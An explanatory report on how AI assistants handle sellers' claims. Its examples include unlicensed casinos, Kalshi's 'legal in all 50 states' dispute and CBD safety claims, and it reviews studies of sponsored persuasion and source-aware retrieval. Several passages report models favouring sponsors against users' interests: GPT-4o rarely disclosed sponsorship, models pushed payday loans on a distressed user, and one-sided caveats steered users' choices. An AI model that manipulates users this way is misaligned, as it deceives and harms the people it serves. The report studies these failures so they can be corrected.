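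The law may also treat the casino and its customers differently. A company that offers online gambling to people in Britain without a licence commits an offence, but a customer who bets with it generally doesn't. Germany and Singapore can punish the customer too. An affiliate that tells British readers "you won't get into trouble for playing here" may be right, but may also wrongly imply that the casino is legal. Customers sometimes even benefit from the casino's illegality. Austrian courts, for example, have ordered unlicensed casinos to repay players' losses.

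Annex I of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a list of banned practices, prohibits stating or "creating the impression that a product can legally be sold when it cannot". The Directive counts services as products. Because the ban extends to impressions, a casino could break it without writing a false sentence, for instance by displaying a Curaçao licence on a site aimed at players in a country where it has no permission to operate. The list also bans false claims that a public or private body has approved a product.

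Applying the Directive still requires establishing under national law that the casino can't legally offer its games there. The ban also concerns selling, so it doesn't settle whether a customer may play. As with the FTC's rules, the fact that a false claim would be illegal is not evidence that the claim is true.

### A live dispute: "legal in all 50 states"

Sometimes an assistant can't check a record to settle whether something is legal, because courts disagree. Kalshi, the largest US prediction market, lets people trade contracts on future events. A contract costs between 1 and 99 cents plus a fee, and pays $1 if the buyer is right, according to *What You Should Know about Kalshi*, a guide from the consumer organisation Truth in Advertising. On its website, Kalshi calls itself "100% legal everywhere in the U.S.", and its social media ads use the phrase "legal in all 50 states".

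Kalshi argues that its event contracts are "swaps", a type of financial derivative that only the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) may regulate. If so, state gambling laws don't apply. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* traces the dispute to the broad definition of "swap" that Congress added to the Commodity Exchange Act in 2010. The CFTC agrees with Kalshi. Levy (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *Utah asks to drop charges against Kalshi and its founders* that Utah and at least 42 other states oppose that view, and that there is litigation in more than 20 states.

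The advertising has become part of the litigation. The Washington Examiner's *Connecticut sues Kalshi to block sports-related wagers* reports that the state's lawsuit cites the "50 states" claim. The lawsuit also alleges that Kalshi advertised itself as "The First Nationwide Legal Sports Betting Platform", which fits poorly with the argument that its contracts aren't bets. Customers have also sued, and the law firm Steptoe's *The Expanding Role of Consumer Protection Laws in Prediction Markets Litigation* describes an "illegal product" theory, in which customers claim that companies deceived them by marketing illegal gambling as lawful trading. These are allegations, and an assistant shouldn't treat either a lawsuit or an advertisement as established fact.

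#### What the courts and the CFTC have decided

In April 2026 a federal appeals court held that Kalshi's sports contracts are swaps and upheld an order that stops New Jersey from enforcing its gambling laws against the company, according to Truth in Advertising. In August another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled for Nevada. *Federal appeals court allows Nevada to ban Kalshi and other prediction markets* (Stutz, 2026) reports that the judges rejected Kalshi's "overly broad reading" of the Commodity Exchange Act, and CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win* (2026) summarizes the ruling as finding that trading sports contracts on Kalshi is gambling. The Ninth Circuit ruled against Kalshi again in September, in a case about sports contracts on tribal lands.

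Vladeck (2026) reports in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* that by 9 November, three appeals courts had split two to one and the Supreme Court had three requests to hear the dispute. Vladeck, who writes a newsletter about the Court, thinks the justices will eventually take it up.

Utah went further than other states. On 28 October it brought 14 criminal charges, 13 of them felonies, against Kalshi and its two founders, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *After Kalshi pulls out of Utah, state moves to drop criminal charges* (2026). The CFTC had sued Utah shortly before to protect the company, but the federal judge in that case indicated that the agency had a "steep hill to climb". Kalshi halted trading in Utah on 23 November. The next day the state asked to drop the charges while keeping the option to refile them if Kalshi returned.

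On 4 December, the CFTC approved a final rule on event contracts. Sieroty (2026), in *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot*, reports that the rule replaces a ban on contracts involving gaming and allows most sports contracts. Contracts on player injuries, referees' decisions and sport below college level still count as contrary to the public interest. Kalshi's lawyer William Havemann told the Ninth Circuit that the rule makes the court's reading of the old ban moot.

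Havemann has a point, because the judges wrote that this part of their ruling would apply until the CFTC amended the ban. But they also held that sports contracts are wagers, not swaps, and a rule about which contracts serve the public interest doesn't obviously change that. The September ruling relied on a separate law about gambling on tribal lands. The new rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication, so it can't apply before February 2027.

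An assistant could easily read too much into news of the rule. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), a newsletter for investors, says the CFTC's actions that week replaced legal ambiguity with "a permanent federal architecture". It also mentions continuing state lawsuits, which a short summary might leave out. The article also reports a CFTC proposal of 3 December, not yet a rule, to restrict how prediction markets advertise, including their use of "risk-free" bonuses and undisclosed payments to influencers.

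#### Applying the four questions

The simplest reading of Kalshi's claim is false because it doesn't hold in every state. Levy reports that, by Kalshi's own account, trading had also stopped in Nevada and partly stopped in Michigan and Washington.

| Place | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New Jersey | An appeals court upheld an order against enforcing state gambling laws on Kalshi |
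| Nevada | An appeals court ruled for the state; Kalshi has halted trading |
| Utah | Kalshi has halted trading; the state can file its charges again |
| Michigan and Washington | Kalshi has partly halted trading |
| Connecticut | The state is suing to block sports contracts |

The answer to "For whom?" can differ for Kalshi and its users. Utah charged the company and its founders. Customers there could still close their positions and withdraw their money, so someone with an open contract was in a different situation from someone who wanted to buy a new one. Age can also matter, because Kalshi accepts customers from the age of 18, while some states restrict sports betting to people aged 21 and over. Whether that restriction applies to Kalshi depends on the main dispute.

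The type of contract matters because the rulings don't treat all types alike. The Ninth Circuit ruled on sports contracts and sent the question of election contracts back to a lower court. According to Sieroty, sports made up 58% of Kalshi's trading volume in November, down from 91% at the start of the year, so a ruling on sports contracts covers a shrinking share of Kalshi's business.

The Congressional Research Service explains that an exchange registered with the CFTC may list a new contract without the agency's approval, after certifying for itself that the contract complies with the law. An assistant that changed "CFTC-regulated" to "CFTC-approved" would therefore make the same mistake as one that changed "FDA registered" to "FDA approved".

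The date may be the easiest condition to miss, because out-of-date pages on this dispute are often accurate and well written. The only appeals court decision in the Truth in Advertising guide is Kalshi's win in April. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), published in June, is only the proposal that came before December's rule. An assistant that relied on either page alone would describe the law as it stood months ago.

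Since no court has settled the dispute for the whole country, the assistant can't say that event contracts are legal in all 50 states or that they are illegal everywhere. But it can still answer the practical question for a user in Utah, where Kalshi stopped accepting new positions in November 2026. If a user is in a state where Kalshi still operates and no court has ruled, the assistant can say that the service is available, that the federal regulator considers it lawful, and that the appeals courts disagree about whether states can ban its sports contracts.

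## Writing the answer: leave out, attribute, qualify, correct or warn

A good standard for an assistant's answer is that, as a whole, it should leave the user no more confident in a product than the evidence allows. An answer can fail this standard even if every sentence in it is true. For example, "The company says its gummies are completely safe" can be an accurate report of the company's claim even if the gummies make people ill.

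### Asserting a claim or reporting it

An assistant that writes "These gummies are safe" vouches for the claim, while one that writes "According to the site, these gummies are safe" only reports that the site made it. The second sentence is faithful to its source, but a user who asked "Are these gummies safe?" wants to know whether to take them, and will probably read it as a yes with a source attached. The philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 account of conversation explains why. Listeners assume that speakers are trying to give relevant and well-supported answers, so they infer that a speaker who repeats a claim without comment finds it credible.

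An assistant can test whether attribution is enough by asking what would happen to a user who acted on the sentence if the source were wrong. Attribution is enough for a shop's listed price, because if the price is out of date, the user sees the right one at the checkout and loses a minute. It isn't enough for a site's claim that its gummies are safe, because they may interact with the user's medicine, and "according to the site" gives the user no reason to hesitate before taking them.

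How the assistant identifies the source also matters. "According to the 2026 Buyer Guide" suggests an independent reviewer, while "according to the company that sells them" gives the user a reason to doubt the claim. For a safety claim, naming the seller isn't enough, and the assistant should also report what its own check found, such as that it could find no trial of the product.

Sometimes attribution is enough. A user may ask what the company says about side effects, perhaps to complain about it. The claim may also be a promise the seller is free to make, such as a 30-day returns policy, though the user might still want to know whether the seller keeps it.

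### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An assistant that looked for a trial of the gummies, found none and still wrote "completely safe" would break this rule.

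OpenAI made two commitments on commercial influence in its March post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will "never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity" (these are instructions that the model receives before the user's question). It also intends to train models to give answers that benefit the user rather than bring in revenue. The first commitment belongs to the Spec's "red-line principles", which the October revision left unchanged, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026).

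Both commitments restrict OpenAI, not the sellers whose pages ChatGPT retrieves. In the 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI also told its models to treat any commands inside web pages as information rather than instructions, but this rule does not settle how far a model should believe the rest of the page.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its model Claude to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest", and to be sceptical of content from low-quality websites. Anthropic stresses honesty because "people need to be able to trust what AIs like Claude are telling us", a line Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. The constitution counts technically true statements and selective emphasis among the ways to deceive someone, and "The company says it's safe" can be such a statement. But the rule against deception covers attempts to create a false impression,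 and an assistant that carelessly repeats sales copy isn't trying to create one. The careless case fits better under the constitution's separate demand for calibration, which means that Claude's confidence should match the evidence.

These documents describe what the companies want, but the models don't always follow them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

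### The five responses

An assistant can leave out puffery and claims that don't bear on the question. If a user asks for a backpack that fits under an airline seat, the assistant can drop "loved by travellers everywhere" and give the dimensions. Leaving out a claim is a poor choice when the user has already seen it. For example, a user who asks whether gummies are "really completely safe" needs the assistant to address that claim directly.

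Attributing a claim to the seller works well when the seller is well placed to make it and the user can easily check it, as with a battery's capacity or a delivery time. It also works well when the user asks for the seller's position.

When a claim is true under certain conditions, the assistant should qualify it with only the conditions that could affect the user. "Adults can buy these gummies in your state, but you can't take them on your flight to Singapore" is more useful than a list of 50 state laws. The condition should be in the same sentence as the claim, because a reader who skims may miss a later sentence and a program that summarises the answer may drop it.

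If the evidence contradicts a claim that the user has seen or is likely to see, the assistant should correct it. A bare denial may not be enough, as Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert showed in 1994. Their participants read reports about a warehouse fire, one of which mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet. A later report said that the closet had been empty, yet many participants still attributed the fire to the paint and gas. They did so less often when the correction also supplied another cause, arson. An assistant can likewise replace a false claim with the true fact. "CBD commonly causes sleepiness and diarrhoea" gives the user something to remember, while "the claim of no side effects is false" mostly repeats the claim.

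A warning tells the user to do something differently, such as not to pay yet. It should come before the product's name or link, since some users will click the link and read no further. A serious possible loss can justify a warning about a claim that the assistant merely couldn't confirm.

A warning is worth more when the user has more to lose, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose 20% of the casinos that fit a certain description keep players' money, a user plans to deposit $200, and one user in four would act on a warning. The warning would save users $10 each on average (0.2 × $200 × 0.25) and take a few seconds to read. If there were the same 20% chance that a notebook had thinner paper than its seller claims, and the thinner paper made it worth $1 less, a warning would save five cents. The assistant can then attribute the claim or leave it out.

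How the assistant should handle a claim also depends on the request. A summary should tell the user what the page says, so the assistant should include the page's main claim even if it is dubious, attribute it, and add a correction or warning if it is false or dangerous. If the user asks for a fact, the assistant should give the best-supported answer first and the seller's version afterwards, if at all. Recommendations need the strictest standard because the assistant is responsible for its choice even when it attributes the claims behind it. It shouldn't rank a product first because of a claim it can't support.

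### A casino question

Suppose a user in Manchester asks, "Is Copperfinch a fair casino? I'm about to put in £200." Copperfinch, which is invented for this example, advertises a "provably fair" dice game with a house edge of 1% on its site. It also calls itself "fully licensed", referring to a licence from Curaçao. An affiliate calls it "safe and trusted" in a review. The assistant has searched the Gambling Commission's register for the company and the web address and found neither, and it knows of no independent record of payouts.

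A poor answer would be:

> Yes, Copperfinch is a fair and fully licensed casino. Its games are provably fair, and reviewers describe it as safe and trusted.

Even if the assistant attached a citation to every phrase, the user would still believe that the casino can legally serve people in Britain and that someone independent has vouched for it.

A passable answer would be:

> Copperfinch says it is provably fair and fully licensed. Online gambling is risky, so it's a good idea to check that any casino is licensed where you live before you deposit.

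This answer attributes both claims, and a user who followed its advice would be safe. ChatGPT gave British users a similar answer in the Investigate Europe test. But here the assistant has already looked at the register, and it leaves the user to repeat that work, which many users won't do.

A good answer would be:

> I wouldn't deposit there. Copperfinch has a licence from Curaçao but isn't on the Gambling Commission's register, so it can't legally offer games to people in Britain, and you'd have no British regulator to turn to if it kept your money. I found no independent record of whether it pays out. You can check that it hasn't changed the results of its dice game, and the 1% house edge is low, but neither is evidence that you'd get your money. The register lists the casinos that have a British licence.

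The assistant opens with the warning because the user is about to pay. It corrects the impression that "fully licensed" gives, qualifies "provably fair", leaves out "safe and trusted", and credits the casino for its dice game. It doesn't call Copperfinch a fraud, since it has no evidence of fraud.

If the assistant had been unable to search the register, it would have to replace the second sentence with something like "Copperfinch has a licence from Curaçao, but I couldn't search the British register, so it's worth looking there before you pay." This is close to the passable answer, but the user learns exactly what is left to do and why.

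### A supplement question

A second user asks, "Can I take these gummies with my blood pressure tablets?" Each gummy contains 25 mg of CBD, and the seller promises on its page that they are "completely safe" with "no side effects".

A poor answer would be:

> Yes. The manufacturer says the gummies are completely safe and have no side effects.

The attribution is accurate and does nothing for the user, who asked about a combination that the manufacturer didn't mention.

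A passable answer would be:

> The manufacturer says the gummies are completely safe, but you should talk to your doctor before taking any supplement.

The advice is right. But the user has probably seen the same sentence on supplement packets, and they can't tell from the answer that this combination is more serious than taking vitamin C.

A good answer would be:

> I suggest checking whether CBD interacts with your particular tablet before you try the gummies, and taking your tablets as usual in the meantime. CBD can slow the breakdown of some medicines, which can leave more of them in your blood. It can also cause sleepiness and diarrhoea, so the manufacturer's claim of no side effects is wrong. Doses far higher than one gummy a day have raised liver enzymes in some people. I found no trial of these gummies. If you tell me the name of your tablet, I can look up the interaction, and a pharmacist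 can check it too.

A frightened reader might stop the medicine instead of the gummies, so the answer includes an instruction to keep taking the tablets. It also includes the dose, because "CBD raises liver enzymes" alone would overstate the risk.

This answer also fits the approach to medical questions in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version before the reorganisation. OpenAI told its models to "equip the user with information without providing definitive advice" that a licensed professional should give, and to add a concise disclaimer. In one example, a user gets dizzy on standing up. A flat diagnosis violates the guidance, while explaining the likely cause and when to see a doctor complies. In another, a user asks whether to buy a company's shares, and a reply that only says "I'm not a licensed financial advisor" and explains why is also a violation. By this standard, neither "yes"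 nor "ask your doctor" would be enough on its own for the user with the blood-pressure tablets.

### "False", "unsupported" and "I found no independent test"

These phrases make different claims, and each requires the assistant to have done different work.

| Wording | What the assistant needs first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "That's false" | Evidence that contradicts the claim | "No side effects", for gummies that contain CBD |
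| "That's unsupported" | A look at the seller's evidence, which doesn't show what the seller claims | "Clinically proven", when the trial used ten times the dose |
| "I found no independent test" | A search in the places where a test would probably appear | A keyboard that "reduces wrist pressure by 62.3%" |
| "I couldn't check" | An attempt that failed for a practical reason | A licence in a register that the assistant can't search |

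An assistant that uses too strong a phrase makes an overclaim of its own. If it finds no test of the keyboard, for example, it can't conclude that the keyboard strains the wrists. Too weak a phrase also misleads. "I found no independent test" is too mild a response to the claim that CBD has "no side effects", because trials have recorded several.

The assistant should avoid writing "There is no evidence that it works", because a reader can't tell whether ten good trials found no benefit or nobody has run one. It should say which it means. "I found no independent test" is also more useful when the assistant adds what its search covered, as in "I found no independent test in English" or "I found no independent test on the company's site or in the medical literature".

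None of these phrases concerns the seller's honesty. A false claim may come from a careless copywriter or an old version of the product, so saying "the company is lying" requires evidence that the company knew the claim was false. Some claims don't fit the table. For example, an assistant should describe Kalshi's "legal in all 50 states" claim as disputed, then explain who disagrees and which rules apply where the user lives.

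### An assistant that works for a shop

Many shops put an assistant on their site, usually a general model with instructions from the shop. Customers expect it to promote the shop's goods, as a salesperson would. It may describe only what the shop stocks, start with the products the shop most wants to sell, and praise them. But it must not leave a customer with a false belief that affects what they buy.

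OpenAI's 2025 Spec covers part of this. When a business's instructions materially change how a model should respond, the model "must not quietly apply those instructions in a way that would mislead the user". In the Spec's example, a business allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles, then give the distance in kilometres. A shop's assistant could likewise say, "I can only compare the air purifiers we sell. Of those, this one suits a large bedroom best." Without the first sentence, a customer might take "this one is best" as a judgement on the whole market.

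OpenAI made an exception for instructions that the business explicitly marks as confidential, though it still wanted the model to acknowledge a conflict in broad terms where honesty requires it. But a shop could mark "never mention the recall" as confidential, and the rule doesn't make clear enough what should happen then. Anthropic lets businesses restrict which facts Claude reveals, as long as Claude stays honest. A sensible reading of both is that a shop's assistant may decline to answer, provided that the customer can tell it has declined. It could say "I can't discuss that here, but the manufacturer publishes its safety notices", which keeps the shop's secret without misleading anyone, but it couldn't say "There are no known problems", because that would mislead the customer.

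A shop whose assistant repeats "completely safe" from a supplier's description may be held responsible for the claim. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger, Jake Moffatt, who had relied on a chatbot's wrong account of the airline's bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It also didn't accept the correct rule on another page of the airline's website as an excuse, since a customer had no way of knowing whether to believe the chatbot or the page.

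Current models don't reliably keep to such limits when a business asks for promotion. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier and colleagues told models that they worked for a flight-booking site with sponsors, and had a user ask to book with a non-sponsoring airline. GPT-4o brought up a sponsored alternative in 79 of 100 trials, as a salesperson might, but clearly disclosed the sponsorship in only 29% of those cases.

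### Whether labels help

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how much an assistant's wording affects what people choose. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

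| How participants saw the sponsored books | Chose one | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral wording | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without users noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

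The persuasive wording made people more likely to choose a sponsored book. Talking to a model didn't in itself, since the difference between search and neutral chat was too small to be clear. The last column gives the share of the books each participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

The warning and labels lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that labels are useless, because the study's standard errors are consistent with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The researchers also ran the unlabelled condition in January and the labelled one in February, with different participants. Still, more than half of the people who had a warning and could see the labels chose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues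 suggest that users noticed the label without connecting it to the model's arguments. The Mount Sinai study of drug advertisements also found that many models favoured the advertised drug despite a clear label.

An assistant that reads sales pages has to change an enthusiastic paragraph rather than rely on adding "the company says". If a "Sponsored" badge barely changes how people respond to such a paragraph, a short attribution probably won't either. This is an inference, because the experiment tested placed advertising, and nobody compared attributed claims with unattributed ones.

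Outright fabrications were only 3 percentage points more common in the models' descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. But the models wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book, and they added caveats to its rivals much more often than to it (a gap of 55 percentage points). These one-sided caveats were the strongest predictor of a participant choosing a sponsored book, followed by flat descriptions of the rivals. The researchers didn't assign these tactics, so this is a correlation, and some conversations may have invited both caveats and a sponsored choice. But it suggests that honest-sounding caveats can help sell a sponsored product when only its competitors get them.

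How much harm the persuasion did is less clear. After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead, and about a third kept it whether or not a model had persuaded them. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. But the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random from lists of readers' favourites, so these were probably good books. The same technique would do more harm if it persuaded a user to gamble at an unlicensed casino.

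### Asking for a comparison first

Users may be able to protect themselves by changing the question. Wu and colleagues tested 23 models with a user who wanted to fly to Mumbai and two similar flights, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and another at $500 to $700. Most of the models recommended the sponsored flight. *Just Ask for a Table* repeats this test on ten models that anyone can download and two from OpenAI, and adds four requests that a user might make.

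| What the user adds | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

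The request for a table worked best, and it beat what the company running the site could achieve through the model's instructions. When the researchers told GPT-4o in its instructions to act only in the customer's interest, it still recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time, down from 45%. The baseline rate depended heavily on which language model classified the answers. Three classifiers put it at 47%, 65% and 71% for the same answers from the open models, but all three put the rate after the table request below 2%.

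The table may matter less than the paper's title implies. The most successful request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction without a table brought the open models down to 2.4%. A user who wants the cheapest flight can choose as soon as both prices are visible, but a table can't establish whether gummies are safe. If the model fills a "side effects" column from the sellers' own pages, the table will make their claims look like data. A user would do better to ask for a column that shows who made each claim and who tested it.

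One of the open models, IBM's granite-4.0-micro, still chose the sponsored flight 8% of the time. A more serious limit is that users have to know to ask for a table, and those most at risk may be the least likely to. In another test, a person in financial distress asked for help while the model had instructions to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest. The open models promoted such loans in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. The researchers didn't try the table request in this test, so its effect there is unknown.

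The payday figure comes from a search for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so it also counts answers that advise against these loans. After reading 30 answers, the researchers estimate this error at under 2%. By the rule of three, however, finding no mistakes in 30 answers is consistent with an error rate of nearly 10%. Even at that rate, the great majority of answers would have promoted the loans.

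### What happens to claims without a flag

An assistant that flags one claim as doubtful may make the others look better. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) reports this effect for news headlines. When the researchers put warnings on some false headlines, people became less willing to share those, but more willing to share the false headlines without warnings (about 36%, compared with 30% among people who saw no warnings). Readers apparently assumed that somebody had checked the headlines without warnings. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified.

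Katherine Clayton and colleagues tested similar labels in *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020) and found no effect on unlabelled headlines, so any such effect may depend on the design. But they found that a general warning about misleading articles made people doubt true headlines too.

Neither study involved chatbots or products, but the risk seems at least as great in an assistant's answer, because the user knows that the assistant has read the pages. If it disputes a supplement's "no side effects" and then repeats "boosts immunity" without comment, the user could easily assume that the second claim passed the same check. The simplest remedy, which follows from Pennycook's result, is for the assistant to state what it checked, as in "I checked the ingredients and the dose. I didn't check whether it helps with sleep." A general notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't tell the user which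 claims the assistant checked, and Clayton's result suggests that it may make users less likely to believe true claims.

### Whether warnings are paternalistic

A warning leaves adults free to decide for themselves whether to gamble or take CBD, and gives them information to help them decide. In the October Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI criticises a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Its example is a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can mention the possible regret, but it shouldn't treat its guess about the user's later opinion as a decision the user has already made. By the same reasoning, an assistant can tell the user in Manchester that Copperfinch has no British licence, then explain the dice game if the user still wants to know.

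The objection is stronger against lecturing. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and considers it a violation for the model to start with ethical questions instead of the plan. A warning about a casino's licence is more likely to tell users something new than a paragraph on the dangers of gambling, which they usually know about already.

Self-exclusion is a harder case, because a user who asks for casinos outside the national scheme may have joined that scheme to stop themselves from gambling. If so, an assistant that declines to list those casinos is following a decision the user made earlier and asked others to hold them to, rather than replacing the user's judgement with its own. These schemes are meant to hold when people change their minds, and they set a date on which the exclusion ends.

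### Whether warnings become noise

A warning that appears in every answer carries no information. Like an affiliate's automatic praise, it has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it is equally likely whether a product is safe or unsafe. If an assistant warned about 90% of unsafe products and 10% of safe ones, the ratio would be 9 and the warning would be worth reading.

Warnings can lose their effect when too many are unnecessary. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of prescribing software in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of its drug safety alerts. Many of these decisions were right because the alert didn't apply to the patient, but a doctor who is used to correctly dismissing alerts will find it easy to dismiss one that matters.

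An assistant should warn a user only if the warning could change what they do, and it should include the reason. For example, it could say "Check your tablet first, because CBD can slow the breakdown of some medicines" rather than "consult a professional before making any health decision". An assistant that warns less often will sometimes stay silent about a product that turns out to be harmful. Nobody has yet measured the right balance between too many warnings and too few in AI answers, so a developer who sets a threshold has to judge the stakes as well as predict the outcome.

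### Whether warnings wrong honest sellers

A mistaken warning can damage a business. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google, alleging that an AI Overview had wrongly said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River said it had lost customers as a result. An assistant that confuses two casinos with similar names could do the same harm.

Careful wording protects honest sellers as well as users. "I found no independent test" remains true and fair if the product later proves excellent, while "unproven and possibly dangerous" doesn't. It also helps to say when the assistant checked, because a company without a licence that day may get one the following week.

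Accurate caveats can still be unfair if an assistant applies them to only one product, for example by noting that a new brand's moisturiser has no independent test but not that a famous rival's has none either. In the book experiment, one-sided caveats were the pattern most closely linked to people's choices. The assistant should report what its search found for every product it compares, even if this means writing "I found no independent test of either".

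## Building and training systems that allow for source reliability

An assistant can warn a user that a casino has no licence only if the model receives the regulator's register along with the affiliate reviews. Developers can intervene before the search, when the system ranks pages, when the model reads them, and during training. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from small or artificial tests, and hardly any of them used sales pages.

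### Spam rules

Google tells site owners that its AI features find pages through its ordinary search ranking systems. A page that Google demotes or removes as spam is therefore less likely to reach the model. On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also apply to AI responses. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that the change added no new rules.

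Some of these policies apply to the kinds of pages that cause trouble for assistants. Google prohibits "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, as some vendors of promotional articles do. It also acts against pages placed on an established site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking. Its examples include a medical site that hosts a low-quality advertising page about the "best casinos", and a business publication with an unsigned article, copied from an online marketplace, that links to a seller of CBD oils. The sponsored gummies articles that Snopes found on news sites look much like the second example.

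But the policies mainly concern how a page gets its ranking, not whether its claims are true. Google accepts affiliate links, press-release sites, and advertorials that a publication runs for its own readers. A sponsored guide that calls gummies "completely safe" would not obviously break the policies if a newspaper edited, signed and labeled it.

For users in the European Economic Area, Google doesn't penalise pages for borrowing a site's ranking, but it may rank them separately from the rest of the site, so that casino pages compete with other casino pages. This removes the borrowed advantage, but if nearly all the competing pages come from affiliates, an affiliate will still come first. Google's enforcement may also do little for users of other assistants, since nearly all the pages that ChatGPT retrieved in Chen and Koudas's tests were outside Google's top results.

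### A curated collection or the open web

A developer can avoid most promotional pages by letting the model search only a collection that people have vetted. In a study for Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, Einarsson and colleagues compared this approach with open web search. A Gemini model answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 expert-written articles and once from the web.

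The web answers addressed the question 91.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for the curated ones. The curated articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so they often had nothing on the current debate. When a curated answer didn't address the question, it at least included a statement that there was too little information in 87% of cases. But when both kinds of answer addressed the question, reviewers considered 87% of the curated ones publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of the web answers. The reviewers were five social-science students who could see which system had produced each answer, so their expectations may have affected these judgments.

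For sales claims, whether a vetted collection or the open web is the better source depends on the question. A few official registers and medical references cover most questions about casino licences and drug interactions. No vetted collection will include every new air purifier, and any attempt to build one would soon be out of date. A developer could send licence and safety questions to official databases first, and use the open web for prices and reviews.

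Einarsson and colleagues tested a compromise in which the model could search the whole web but had a list of trusted sites in its instructions. The list raised the share of citations that went to those sites only from 12% to 21%. A search tool that returns only listed sites would enforce the list, but users would lose every good site that the list's compiler overlooked.

In the same study, the version built for the public never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in its 287 web answers. In the test of the trusted list, the same model answered the same questions with nearly the same instructions and cited RÚV 50 times, with or without the list. The main differences were that the tests ran a few days apart and the model returned its citations in a different format. Developers should therefore measure sources in the exact version that users will get.

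### Ranking by reliability as well as similarity

Search systems for language models often rank pages by how similar they are to the question. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply that similarity by a reliability value for the type of source:

score = similarity × reliability of the source type

The reliability values were chosen by judgment. Peer-reviewed research gets 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, organizations' reports 0.70, blogs 0.50, user-written pages 0.40, unknown sources 0.35 and AI-generated text 0.30. Affiliate pages have no category, so the example below assumes the system treats them as blogs. A user asks whether CBD gummies are safe, and the system finds the pages below. The similarity scores are invented.

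| Page | Similarity | Reliability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliate's guide to gummy safety | 0.88 | 0.50 (blog) | 0.44 |
| Government page on CBD's side effects | 0.62 | 0.90 (government) | 0.56 |
| Government page on growing hemp | 0.50 | 0.90 (government) | 0.45 |
| The affiliate's guide as a sponsored article on a newspaper's site | 0.88 | 0.75 (established news) | 0.66 |

The government page on side effects moves above the affiliate's guide, as it should. But so does the page on growing hemp, which doesn't answer the question. If the affiliate pays a newspaper to run the guide, the guide returns to first place.

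Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the formula with ten medical questions and 120 documents, ten of them deliberately misleading. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but misleading documents still took 14 of the 50 top-five places, down from 16. They became less common for four questions. For two others they became more common, perhaps because the new ranking also pushed down harmless blogs that had ranked above them. With only ten questions, these differences could be due to chance.

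Even this modest result came from favourable conditions. All the misleading documents were labelled "AI-generated" or "user-generated", so the system could identify unreliable sources by type. Web pages don't come with accurate labels, and sponsored guides are designed not to look sponsored. When the researchers gave misleading documents the labels of better sources, the formula was worse at keeping them out.

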